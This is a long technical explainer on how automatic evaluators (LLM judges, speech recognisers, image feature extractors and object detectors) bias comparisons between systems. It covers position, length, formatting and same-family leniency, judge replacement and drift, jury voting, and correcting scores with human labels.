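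Judging each pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties removes the advantage an output gets from its position. It also discards any real preference the judge had on the contradictory pairs, including bias towards its own model family. Among the pairs where the open judges gave consistent verdicts, same-family preference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7. Awuni and colleagues warn against treating the larger figure as a correction, because the consistent pairs came disproportionately from the more consistent judges.

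Ties also lower accuracy when one answer is clearly better. On LLMBar, a set of such pairs with misleading distractors, order swapping lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. But a judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges matched the reference on only 60 to 69% of the JudgeBench pairs where order didn't change the verdict. On the other pairs, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, so accuracy across both orders is always 50%.

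The order in which a judge sees two outputs matters less when one system is much better than the other. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model on 80 items. Swapping the order didn't change the overall winner for either of two judges, even over ten repeated runs.

### Length

Length bias favours the system that usually writes longer answers. Randomising the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias, because an answer is the same length in either position.

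Length bias is hard to measure because a longer answer may also be more complete. In the medical study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 positions, but part of that rise may reflect useful detail. Soumik separated length from completeness by lengthening 50 answers without adding facts, then subtracting the share of verdicts favouring the short versions from the share favouring the long ones.

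Llama 3.3 70B (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred the longer answers. GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04), and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). A long-winded system could therefore gain under Llama and lose slightly under Claude. When the short version had lost real content, every judge picked the complete one at least 88% of the time.

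The kind of extra text also matters. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges on short statements, some with an added clause that sounded authoritative but contained no information. Many judges rewarded this clause but penalised obvious padding. Collecting more comparisons didn't correct the list of top candidates, though researchers can try to remove the effect of length statistically.

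### Formatting

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's experiments. The judges compared two versions of the same answer, one in plain prose and one in markdown with headings, lists and bold type. Soumik tested both orders to remove the effect of position. The preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, +0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.10 for GPT-4o. A score of +0.76 means that the judge chose the markdown version 88% of the time, if there were no ties.

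Readers may find markdown easier to use, so judges aren't necessarily wrong to prefer it. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73 to 97% of the time. The human figure is rough, because one of the two was Soumik and they agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, but the gap is still wide for most of the judges.

This bias gives neither system an advantage if both format their answers in the same way, but it can repeatedly favour a system that uses headings and lists over one that writes paragraphs. The size of the advantage depends on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4 always chose markdown for maths and factual questions but had no overall preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose. A system that uses markdown could therefore have a large lead on technical questions and lose it on stories.

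## Do published results survive a change of evaluator?

Some results change little when a second evaluator scores the same outputs. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 language models a graduate economics exam and measured how much an irrelevant passage lowered their accuracy. On a sample of 2,634 answers, the loss was 15.0 percentage points when Grok 4.3 was the judge and 15.2 when Gemini 3.1 Pro was.

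The exam had 60 problems, each in two versions, one of which added a red herring of about 37 words that didn't change the correct answer. Every model answered both versions several times. Across all 45,402 scored answers, the red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

The two judges agreed on 97.6% of the sample. Gemini accepted 56 answers that Grok rejected, and rejected only 6 that Grok accepted. Measured accuracy was therefore about 1.9 points higher with Gemini than with Grok, but this gap was almost the same with and without the red herring, so the red herring's measured effect differed by only 0.2 points between the judges.

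Both judges had the correct answer and a worked solution, which probably explains much of their agreement. In the solar-cell experiment, an answer key mattered more than the choice of judge. Two judges can also make the same mistake, but Akimitsu also used a simple matching rule, with no judge, to grade 7,434 short answers. The red herring lowered scores by 21.0 points on those answers and by 10.3 points on the answers that a judge graded, so the judge did not create the effect. The judge may have understated it, since an imperfect evaluator shrinks gaps, but the two sets of answers also came from different kinds of problem.

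### Why a contrast within one model is sturdier than a ranking

Akimitsu compared each model's results with and without the red herring. If a judge is lenient towards a model's writing style, it overrates that model in both cases, so subtracting one result from the other removes much of the error. In a ranking of different models, the error can remain because the judge may not be equally lenient towards all of them.

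In the earlier example, the evaluator rejects 10% of correct answers from both systems but accepts 30% of A's wrong answers and 60% of B's. Suppose a red herring lowers each system's true accuracy by 10 points.

| System | True accuracy | True accuracy with red herring | Score | Score with red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% | 78% | 72% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 81% | 78% |

The scores correctly show that the red herring hurts both systems, but they put the systems in the wrong order and make the damage to A look twice as large as the damage to B. The direction of an effect is therefore more reliable than its size, and comparing effect sizes between models is nearly as risky as ranking the models. Akimitsu also reports that models that reason by default lose about as much accuracy as models that can't reason. That finding depends more on the judge treating the models alike, and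 the published check with a second judge covers only the average effect.

Even the direction of a difference is reliable only if the evaluator's error rates stay the same in both conditions. In Crayton's study of invented facts, the scorer's false alarm rate appeared to vary with the prompt, and a rise of 2.3 points became one of 9.3. A red herring could similarly make wrong answers more convincing. But Akimitsu's judges had the answer key, so a convincing argument was unlikely to sway them.

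### Safety ratings from three judges

Rankings can stay the same when the judge changes if the gaps between models are wide. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts about risks to children, such as a child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot or an adult's attempt to exploit a minor. Three judges scored every response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (seriously harmful). A response counted as a failure if the weighted average of its scores was at least 1.7.

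In the panel, Claude Opus 4.6 had 70% of the weight, GPT-5.4 had 25% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 5%. The researchers chose these weights and the cut-off to match labels from parents and clinicians as closely as possible. The panel's agreement with the human labels (Cohen's kappa) was 0.55, about the same as between two parents (0.52). The panel's score may be slightly too high, since the researchers tuned it to agree with human labels.

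| Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 33.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.0% |

The two best models are both Claude models, and a Claude model had most of the weight in judging them. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore recalculated the failure rates with equal weights and with Opus removed from the panel. Opus 4.6 still had a relatively low failure rate and GPT-5.4 a relatively high one. Single judges also gave broadly the same comparison, except for Gemini, which was the least stable of the three and agreed least with the human labels.

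The researchers then estimated same-family leniency from 7,489 individual verdicts. Their statistical model treats the log-odds that a judge marks a response unacceptable as a sum:

log-odds of failure = judge's strictness + responding model's tendency to fail + same-family effect

The first two terms account for judges that are harsh on everyone and models that actually fail more often. The same-family effect was −0.350, which lowers the odds of a failing verdict by about 30%. If two judges were equally strict, a response with a 32% chance of failing under an unrelated judge would have about a 25% chance under a judge from its own family.

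That leniency is far too small to explain the gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose tendencies to fail differed by 1.834 on the same scale. But Gemini, Grok and Kimi were all within 0.11 of one another, less than a third of the leniency effect, so a different panel could easily rank them in another order. The analysis left out two of the seven models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so it doesn't show how much leniency contributed to Fable's first place.

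The failure rates depend on the cut-off the researchers chose. About 33 of GPT-5.4's 500 responses scored between 1.5 and 2.0, so a slightly different cut-off would move its failure rate by a few percentage points. The instructions to the judges matter too. When the judges saw no human-labelled examples and a response failed only if most judges scored it 3 or higher, agreement with the human labels fell to 0.36.

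### Image scores and the choice of feature extractor

Other results reverse when the evaluator changes. Noise removal appeared to help or harm speech depending on the recogniser, and small judge models without an answer key ranked the worst solar-cell system first. The usual score for image generators can be just as sensitive to the network used to compute it.

That score is the Fréchet distance. A fixed neural network, the feature extractor, turns each image into a long list of numbers. The tester calculates the mean (μ) and covariance (Σ) of those numbers for a set of real images and for a set of generated ones, then computes:

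distance = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. When the extractor is Inception-v3, an older network for classifying images, the distance is called the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID.

*HistoFID* (2026) compared the same sets of medical tissue images with six extractors and found that the distance varied about thirty-fold. Scores from different extractors therefore can't be compared directly, though this doesn't affect rankings if the extractors differ only in scale, as inches and centimetres do. Scores can also differ between versions of one extractor. *GPIC* (2026) tested small, base and large sizes of DINOv2, a newer image network, and found that adding registers, which are extra tokens that reduce artefacts in the network's features, lowered the distance at every size.

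The choice of extractor can also change which generator scores better. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) trained image generators directly to reduce the Fréchet distance. Generators trained with newer extractors produced better-looking images than those trained with Inception, but had worse FIDs.

Training with Inception reduced one generator's FID to 0.72, while *AdvFD* (2026) gives 1.68 for real photographs held back from the reference set. By this measure, the generated images were more realistic than real photographs. On an average over six extractors, scaled so that the held-back photographs score 1, the best score from the same training method was 1.89. This is more believable, since it places the generated images further from the reference set than real photographs.

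*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) shows that the FID can weigh the features Inception extracts very unevenly. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, one direction in Inception's 2,048-dimensional feature space accounted for 24.0% of the FID, and three directions accounted for 30.3%. A change in a few features can therefore affect the score more than changes in many others. The FID also compares whole sets of images, so a change that improves each image can still worsen the score if it makes the set less like the reference photographs.

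### When generators improve and the evaluator stays the same

An evaluator can become less accurate even if it doesn't change. *GenEval*, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether image generators follow prompts such as "five cars on the street". An object detector finds the objects in each image, and a program checks their number, position and colour. The results agreed well with human judgments when the benchmark came out. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that by December 2025, the original benchmark's scores for current generators differed from human judgments by as much as 17.7 percentage points.

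Part of the problem is that as generators improve, detector errors make up a larger share of the failures reported. Suppose a detector wrongly rejects 5% of correct images and never accepts a wrong one. If a generator is right half the time, about 5% of the images the detector rejects are correct. If the generator is right 99% of the time, that share rises to 83% with the same detector.

That arithmetic can't explain an error of 17.7 points, because a detector with those error rates would never be off by more than 5 points. To be off by 17.7, it must reject at least 17.7% of correct images or accept at least 17.7% of wrong ones. So the detector must also have become worse at judging images, presumably because newer generators produce images unlike those it handled well in 2023.

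*EPIC* (2026), which presents a method for making image generators follow complex prompts, includes a small check of GenEval's verdicts. GPT-5.5 re-evaluated 227 images that the original evaluator had failed and judged that 190 of them (83.7%) did satisfy the prompt, including 29 of the 41 for prompts about colour. This fits the drift that Kamath and colleagues found, but GPT-5.5 is also an automatic evaluator and may have been too lenient. It reviewed only failures, and only from one system. Because it did not review images from the two rival systems that had scored higher than EPIC on GenEval, we don't know whether using GPT-5.5 would have changed the ranking.

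Judges trained for grading have a similar problem. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (ICLR, 2026), Singh, Xu and colleagues trained three base models in three ways each, making nine judges. Each judge had to pick the correct answer from pairs of answers to competition-style maths problems, with both answers in a pair written by the same model. Four older, weaker models wrote one set of pairs, and five newer, stronger models wrote the other. The older models solved 17 to 26% of the problems, and the newer ones solved 42 to 50%.

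All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Some of that drop may occur because strong models' mistakes are harder to spot. To get a cleaner estimate of the effect of outdated training data, Singh and colleagues also trained judges on the newer models' answers and tested both groups of judges on the same new pairs. The updated judges did better in every case, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

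Updating a judge did little harm to its grading of older answers. The updated judges ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on those answers. Developers may not need to retrain a judge from scratch. When the researchers continued training three of the old judges on newer answers, the drop in accuracy between old and new answers shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points, from 3.2 to 0.8, and from 1.6 to 0.4.

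New questions often reduced judges' performance more than new systems did. In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges did worse on questions that were not in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Refreshing a benchmark with new questions may therefore reduce a trained judge's performance more than a better generator would.

The experiment uses model strength as a stand-in for age, and the two don't match perfectly. Qwen 2.5 7B is in the newer group but came out a month before Ministral 8B, which is in the older one. The results also can't show whether an ageing judge would rank different systems in the wrong order, because each pair came from one model.

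### Replacing the judge

When developers replace an older judge, the scores before and after the change no longer measure quite the same thing. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this evaluator-replacement ambiguity in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. If the scores change, the new judge may be more capable or have different biases, or the software may be parsing its verdicts differently.

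One study compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 as evaluators on four datasets. Across 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases, the only reliable gains came from increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and only on two of the datasets. On LLMBar, a set of paired answers, that increase raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 67.8%. On PandaLM, another set of paired answers, the smallest Qwen3 model scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. Between consecutive MiniMax releases, accuracy on paired answers never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points.

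In their experiment with debates between judges, pairing Qwen3 1.7B with a much stronger judge appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded a vote for the first answer whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore have come from verdicts becoming easier for the software to read. Replacing a judge with one that formats its verdicts differently could shift scores in the same way.

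A new judge can be as accurate as the old one and still give different scores. Two judges that are each right on 75% of pairs can disagree on as many as half of them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) measured how much this matters when a judge picks the best items from a fixed set. They had old and new versions of three open models score machine-learning research proposals, then checked how much of the top 30% changed.

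| Change of judge | Average score | Share of top 30% replaced | Excess over rerunning the same judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% | 14 points |

The last column matters because a judge can give different verdicts on the same case without any update. *Pinned and Still Unstable* found that the share of verdicts that varied between repeated runs differed about 40-fold across judges. For Claude Haiku, it was about 0.4% of 5,000 cases on one benchmark. Much of the turnover in Qwen's and Mistral's verdicts was this run-to-run variation, while nearly all of Gemma's came from the new version.

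An average can also mislead. Gemma's average score hardly moved between versions because the new version scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher. This may have been an improvement, so a result that changes with the judge isn't necessarily less accurate than before. On a separate set of proposals with known flaws, the new versions of both Gemma and Qwen separated good from bad far more clearly than the old ones.

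The new Mistral version was worse at this task. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different explanation for each and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in scores, and the problem did not appear when the same version reviewed code. A tester who checked only its explanations, or only its performance on code, would have missed the problem.

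For Qwen, a straight-line formula for converting old scores into new ones usually corrected most of the average shift when fitted to at least 40 proposals. But for both Qwen and Gemma, even a line fitted to all 220 proposals explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. No formula based on the old score alone can restore the proposals' order, because two proposals with the same old score may need different new ones.

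The risk is greatest in a series of scores over time. Suppose an old judge scores version 1 of a chatbot at 78%, and a new judge scores version 2 at 74%. The chatbot appears to have become worse, but if the new judge scores version 1 at 70%, version 2 is 4 points better by the new standard. The developer can find this out only by keeping version 1's outputs and rescoring them with the new judge.

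If the provider withdraws the old judge, nobody can use it to score version 2, and the old series ends. A provider can also update a model without changing its name. Akimitsu notes that a request naming a model goes to whichever build the provider is serving at the time, and therefore recorded the model identifier returned with each answer. Open models are safer in this respect because a tester can keep an exact copy.

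Zhang and Yang recommend that before switching judges, a developer score a small, varied set of saved items with both, using about 200 calls. If the new judge gives most items the same score, the developer should not use it. If it changes the items' order more than repeated runs of the same judge would, the developer should rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge. If scores are only higher or lower overall, converting them may be enough.

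A small check can still understate how much a new judge changes the verdicts. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with the stricter GPT-5.5, 12.5% of 48 test proposals moved to the other side of the cut-off. On the larger set, 33% moved, and a conversion based on the small set reduced this to 19%.

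## How can evaluators be matched, restricted or combined?

Anyone comparing two systems should score both with the same version of the same evaluator. The prompt, text normalisation rules and treatment of runaway transcripts should also stay the same, because any of these can change a ranking. This prevents false gains and losses from switching evaluators partway through, but it doesn't make the comparison fair by itself.

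An evaluator's error rates depend on the kinds of mistake a system makes, even when the evaluator stays the same. Suppose two synthetic voices each make 100 mistakes on the same scripts. Voice A mostly drops words, and 90 of its mistakes show up in the speech recogniser's transcripts. Voice B mostly reads scores and model names wrongly but fluently, and only 40 of its mistakes show up. B therefore appears to make fewer than half as many mistakes as A, although the recogniser, scripts and rules were identical. To detect this difference in error rates, the tester has to check the evaluator's verdicts on each voice separately.

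### Matching the evaluator to the audience and the systems

The tester can have a few listeners transcribe some of the recordings to check that a recogniser predicts how much people will understand. The check has to cover every condition in the comparison, since wav2vec2 matched listeners on cleaned speech but not on noisy speech. A recogniser that passes may still miss the misread "Il-76".

A general speech recogniser may be too inaccurate to use for less common languages. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test of synthetic speech in Pashto, uses a recogniser built for that language and checked on held-out recordings. It reports other recognisers' results separately and runs its main recogniser on natural speech as a baseline.

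The evaluator should also be unrelated to both systems, which is harder to establish. A developer may have used a recogniser to select outputs, provide rewards, filter training data or write the transcripts the system learned from. Yu and Kang recommend reporting word error rates from at least two recogniser families with separate training lineages. This guards against bias towards a related system, but two families can still make the same mistakes. HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 agreed closely in Yu and Kang's study, which could reflect shared errors rather than accuracy.

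### Taking context away from a recogniser

A speech recogniser can mask a pronunciation error by using context to produce the right text. To reduce this risk, the tester can have it transcribe the risky passage without the surrounding sentence, or switch off any external language model, which is one source of bias towards likely words. Neither method helps when two pronunciations share a spelling, because the correct transcript is the same for both.

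One remedy is to limit the characters a recogniser can write. *UtterTune* (2025), a method for controlling pronunciation in synthetic speech, forced Whisper to write only kana when it transcribed Japanese words that are hard to read. The synthesiser CosyVoice 2 had a character error rate of 10.1% when given ordinary spelling and 6.0% when given the pronunciation in kana. Whisper can still write the likely kana for an unlikely sound, because it predicts likely text. *UtterTune* also left out recordings with error rates above 50% to avoid serious recogniser failures, but this could also remove recordings that the synthesiser had garbled.

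Another remedy is to score phonemes, the individual speech sounds, instead of words. *Myovox* (2026), which decodes speech from facial muscle activity, measures its phoneme error rate without a dictionary or language model. This rate reflects only the acoustic model, whereas the word error rate also depends on those later stages.

Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues (2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of phoneme scoring in *PEDBench*. For each of 361 combinations of word and pronunciation error, they had a synthetic voice say the mispronounced word by itself, in a sentence and in a longer passage. The table shows how many of the errors each model both found and identified correctly, and how many correct sounds it wrongly flagged.

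| Model | Errors found in single words | In sentences | In passages | Correct sounds flagged in passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZIPA-CTC | 79% | 82% | 85% | 9.4% |
| W2V2P-XLSR53 | 80% | 81% | 82% | 15.1% |
| GPT-Audio-1.5 | 72% | 58% | 49% | 9.1% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72% | 24% | 16% | 9.5% |

The first two are specialised phoneme recognisers, and surrounding text didn't reduce the share of errors they found. Gemini missed most of the errors once the word was in a sentence. It more likely wrote the expected pronunciation than lost its place in the longer recordings, because losing its place should also have made it flag many more correct sounds, and that rate rose only from 8.4% to 9.5%. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is also built on a language model but showed no such drop, finding 66% of the errors in single words and 70% in passages.

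Phoneme scoring produces many false alarms. In passages, only about one in 13 of ZIPA-CTC's flags correctly identified a planted error. People also find it hard to label phonemes consistently. When trained annotators relabelled 100 recordings of non-native speakers, they reproduced only 40% of the errors in the original labels. False alarms cancel out of a comparison if they are equally common for both voices, but a good synthesiser makes so few real errors that the false alarms would far outnumber them. Phoneme scoring is therefore better suited to short, risky passages, with a listener checking the flags, than to whole scripts.

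### Scoring speech without a transcript

Ulgen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Objective Evaluation of Prosody and Intelligibility in Speech Synthesis*, avoid transcripts altogether. They use HuBERT to turn each short slice of audio into numbers, then assign the slice to one of a fixed set of clusters, such as 500. The cluster labels are called discrete tokens. A second network, trained on 960 hours of audiobook readings, learns which tokens usually follow from a given text. The score for a synthetic recording is the average log-probability of its tokens:

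score = (1 ÷ T) × Σ log p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, x)

Here T is the number of tokens, cᵢ is the i-th token and x is the text written as phonemes. Speech that matches how the text should sound gets a higher score.

On recordings from about 200 modern synthesisers, the method's average scores for each system had a correlation of 0.72 with listeners' ratings, compared with 0.62 for the word error rate. For individual recordings, the correlations were 0.43 and 0.32. Listeners were rating overall quality, which depends on much more than whether the voice reads the text correctly. On a collection that included older synthesisers, a version of the method that did not use the text matched the ratings better than one that did (correlations of 0.57 and 0.48 for individual recordings).

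The token score can still miss a misreading, even though correct spelling can't mask one. One wrong syllable barely changes an average over a whole news report. Software also has to convert the text to phonemes, and a mistake there would give the network the wrong reference pronunciation, as happened with one of the Japanese financial terms.

Removing context doesn't always reduce agreement with listeners. Ménestrel and colleagues tested recognisers on single words, both alone and with unrelated words from the same speaker added as a carrier sentence. Together, the twelve recognisers explained 40% of the variation in listeners' scores using the words alone, 34% with the carrier, and 44% when both versions were combined. However, the listeners had also heard single words. Agreement with people who hear whole sentences could be much lower, since the usual sentence test ranked the voice-disguising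 programs differently.

### What a judge needs to see

A tester using a language-model judge should hide the authors' names and show each pair of outputs in both orders. Hiding the names still leaves most of the judge's preference for outputs from its own model family.

Withholding the source material from a judge does far more harm than choosing a cheaper model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared how judges looked for errors with and without this material. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. The judge found nothing wrong with this cautious answer in three runs without the passages, but when it could read them, it pointed out that one gave a price range.

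Three judges were tested on 1,100 claims and scored by balanced accuracy, on which guessing gets 50%. They scored between 56.5% and 58.7% without the source documents, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but price made far less difference than access to the source.

Adding a correct answer can undo that benefit. In the study, a judge checked news summaries sentence by sentence, sometimes with the original article and sometimes with a summary written by a person. The last column below applies the formula for a shrinking gap, assuming the judge treats both systems alike.

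| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Share of a true gap that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 13% |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 54% |
| Article and human summary | 93% | 70% | 24% |

The human summary led the judge to flag correct sentences, probably because the judge treated anything missing from that summary as unsupported, even though an article can have many good summaries. But the reference answer helped on questions with one correct answer, where a judge scored 91.9% with it, 85.2% with the background material and 64.5% with neither.

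A judge can work from a small part of the source. When given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its error-detection rate, although false alarms rose from 3.4 to 3.7 per error-free answer. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint reduced false alarms to 2.9. In another run, giving the judge a plausible document from a different question raised them from 12.4 to 20.9.

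Kumar and colleagues recorded their predictions before running the experiments, and only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met their thresholds. Their theory of why judges need the source is therefore less well supported than their measurements. The source had a large effect for all three judges, but the evidence that a reference summary does harm comes from one judge on one set of articles.

### From juries to effective votes

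A tester who can't find one fair judge may use several. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a jury of three smaller models from different developers (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5) as a cheaper alternative to GPT-4. The models voted on whether answers were right, or had their scores averaged when a task had no single right answer. The jury cost about an eighth to a seventh as much as GPT-4.

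On three sets of factual questions, the jury's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, compared with 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83 for GPT-4. But Haiku's agreement on its own was 0.75, 0.89 and 0.87, so most of the advantage came from using judges that were better at this task. The jury had a clearer benefit for comparing systems, because on harder questions the error in its scores varied less from system to system (a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5).

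Majority voting works best when judges make mistakes on different questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how often they do. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. The questions were about what can be inferred from a text, and 100 people had labeled each one. The judges also chose between two chatbot answers on each of 1,000 items from RewardBench.

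Kohli converted the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of votes. If n judges have errors of equal variance, σ², and every pair has the correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. The average of m independent judges would have a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

On RewardBench, the average correlation was 0.44. Nine judges therefore provided about two effective votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.44)). Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.44, or about 2.3.

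On the three inference datasets, the panel had between 2.2 and 2.5 effective votes. The best single judge was more accurate than the panel's majority verdict on two of them (84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%) and nearly tied with it on the other (71.8% to 72.0%). The best judge also beat the panel on RewardBench, by 95.5% to 92.7%. Weighting the judges by accuracy or estimating their error rates barely helped the panel. However, a tester needs trusted labels to know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice without them.

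Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. On the first dataset, all nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the panel's mistakes may be defensible, because the official answer was the most popular label among 100 people who sometimes disagreed.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the exercise with 32 judges on samples from the same three datasets and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. The number depends on the votes' purpose. The panels did as well as 2.3 to 3.8 randomly drawn human labels at reproducing the spread of human opinion on each question.

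### Balancing families and finding independent judges

Choosing judges from different families counters favouritism, but doesn't ensure that they make different mistakes. If systems A and B each have one judge from their own family on the panel, the two judges' biases cancel out when they are equally strong. In practice they cancel only approximately, because judges from some families show stronger favouritism than others. Awuni and colleagues found that the composition of the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that balanced the families.

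Judges from different families can still get the same questions wrong. In Kohli's panel, each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined judges from different developers. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families reduced the panel from nine judges to seven and lowered its effective number of independent votes from 2.18 to 1.93. The smaller panel size alone would have lowered it only to 2.09, so the remaining judges' errors were more alike than those of the full panel.

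Judges' mistakes don't necessarily cancel out just because they are independent. Two judges might each wrongly favour system A in a random tenth of comparisons. Their mistakes would mostly fall on different comparisons, but the panel would still overrate A. Balancing the panel across model families also won't remove a preference for headings and lists if every judge shares it.

Testers can look for independence directly by comparing judges' errors on labelled questions. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. In all eight cases they tried, some replacement raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, but these largely duplicated one another. They chose the replacements and measured the gains on the same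 questions, so the gains may be smaller on new ones.

### Choosing a voting rule for recognisers

When several recognisers check the same speech, the voting rule determines which mistakes become rarer. Suppose each recogniser accepts 30% of misread passages and rejects 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for passing a passage | Misread passages accepted | Correct passages rejected | Share of a true gap that survives |
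|---|---|---|---|
| One recogniser accepts it | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Either of two accepts it | 51% | 1% | 48% |
| Both of two accept it | 9% | 19% | 72% |
| At least two of three accept it | 22% | 3% | 76% |

Accepting a passage when either recogniser accepts it suits rare names, while requiring both to accept it suits scores and units. The recognisers make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the improvement from combining them.

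Ménestrel and colleagues show that combining many recognisers can still work well for averages. Their twelve recognisers together explained 98.5% of the variation in average intelligibility between six types of speech. However, this result rests on only six averages, all for speech that was fairly easy to understand. A simple count of right answers worked as well as weighting the recognisers by their confidence.

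### A plan for comparing two synthetic voices

Suppose a news broadcaster is choosing between synthetic voices A and B and cares most about whether they read its scripts correctly. It asks both developers which recognisers they used to build their systems. A's developer generates several readings of each sentence and uses Distil-Whisper to pick one, so the broadcaster rules out the Whisper family. It chooses a transducer and a CTC recogniser without a language model, after checking that neither was trained on Whisper's transcripts or used to train B. It then fixes their versions and the text rules, and caps the error rate that any one recording can contribute.

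The test set has 800 randomly chosen sentences and a separate set of 200 passages with scores, units and model names. Both voices receive the scripts as journalists write them, since the broadcaster will use the voices that way. A newsreader also records everything. Borodin and colleagues recommend breaking down the recogniser's errors on such human recordings by word frequency, and keeping the words it misses in the results. Other recognisers or, preferably, listeners should check disputed rare words.

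The broadcaster scores the reading each voice would normally deliver. It also scores one unselected reading from A, to separate the voice's quality from the effect of selection. Generating more readings until a recogniser accepts one wouldn't solve the problem of rare words. When Borodin and colleagues simulated this, 69 to 80% of the sentences that never passed contained a word that the recogniser had missed in the human recording and in every synthetic one.

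Both recognisers score the 800 sentences. For the 200 risky passages, two listeners judge every recording from both voices, whether or not its transcript looks right, without knowing which voice they are hearing or seeing the transcripts. At ten seconds each, the 400 recordings take each listener a little over an hour. Before seeing any results, the broadcaster decides to name a winner on ordinary sentences only if both recognisers agree and both confidence intervals exclude zero. Suppose they do, and the results are:

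| Measure (invented results) | Newsreader | Voice A | Voice B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate on ordinary sentences, CTC recogniser | 3.0% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Word error rate on ordinary sentences, transducer | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Risky passages that match the script, transducer | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| Risky passages read correctly, listeners | 99% | 80% | 90% |

A is better on ordinary sentences, and B is better on risky passages by 10 points (95% interval roughly 3 to 17). The transducer's transcripts alone would have shown almost no difference on the risky passages. The broadcaster reports all four rows, along with the recognisers' versions, the text rules, any recordings it left out, A's use of Distil-Whisper and A's score without selection. It doesn't average the rows into one score, because B suits the sports desk and A suits bulletins with few figures.

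## How far can human labels correct an evaluator's scores?

The broadcaster's listeners could judge all 400 risky recordings, but a tester with tens of thousands of outputs can only ask people to check a sample. The labels from that sample, called the calibration set, can still improve the scores on everything else. If they show how often the evaluator accepts wrong outputs (a) and rejects correct ones (r), the tester can run the score formula backwards. This turns the evaluator's score, q, into an estimate of the true accuracy, p:

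p = (q − a) ÷ (1 − a − r)

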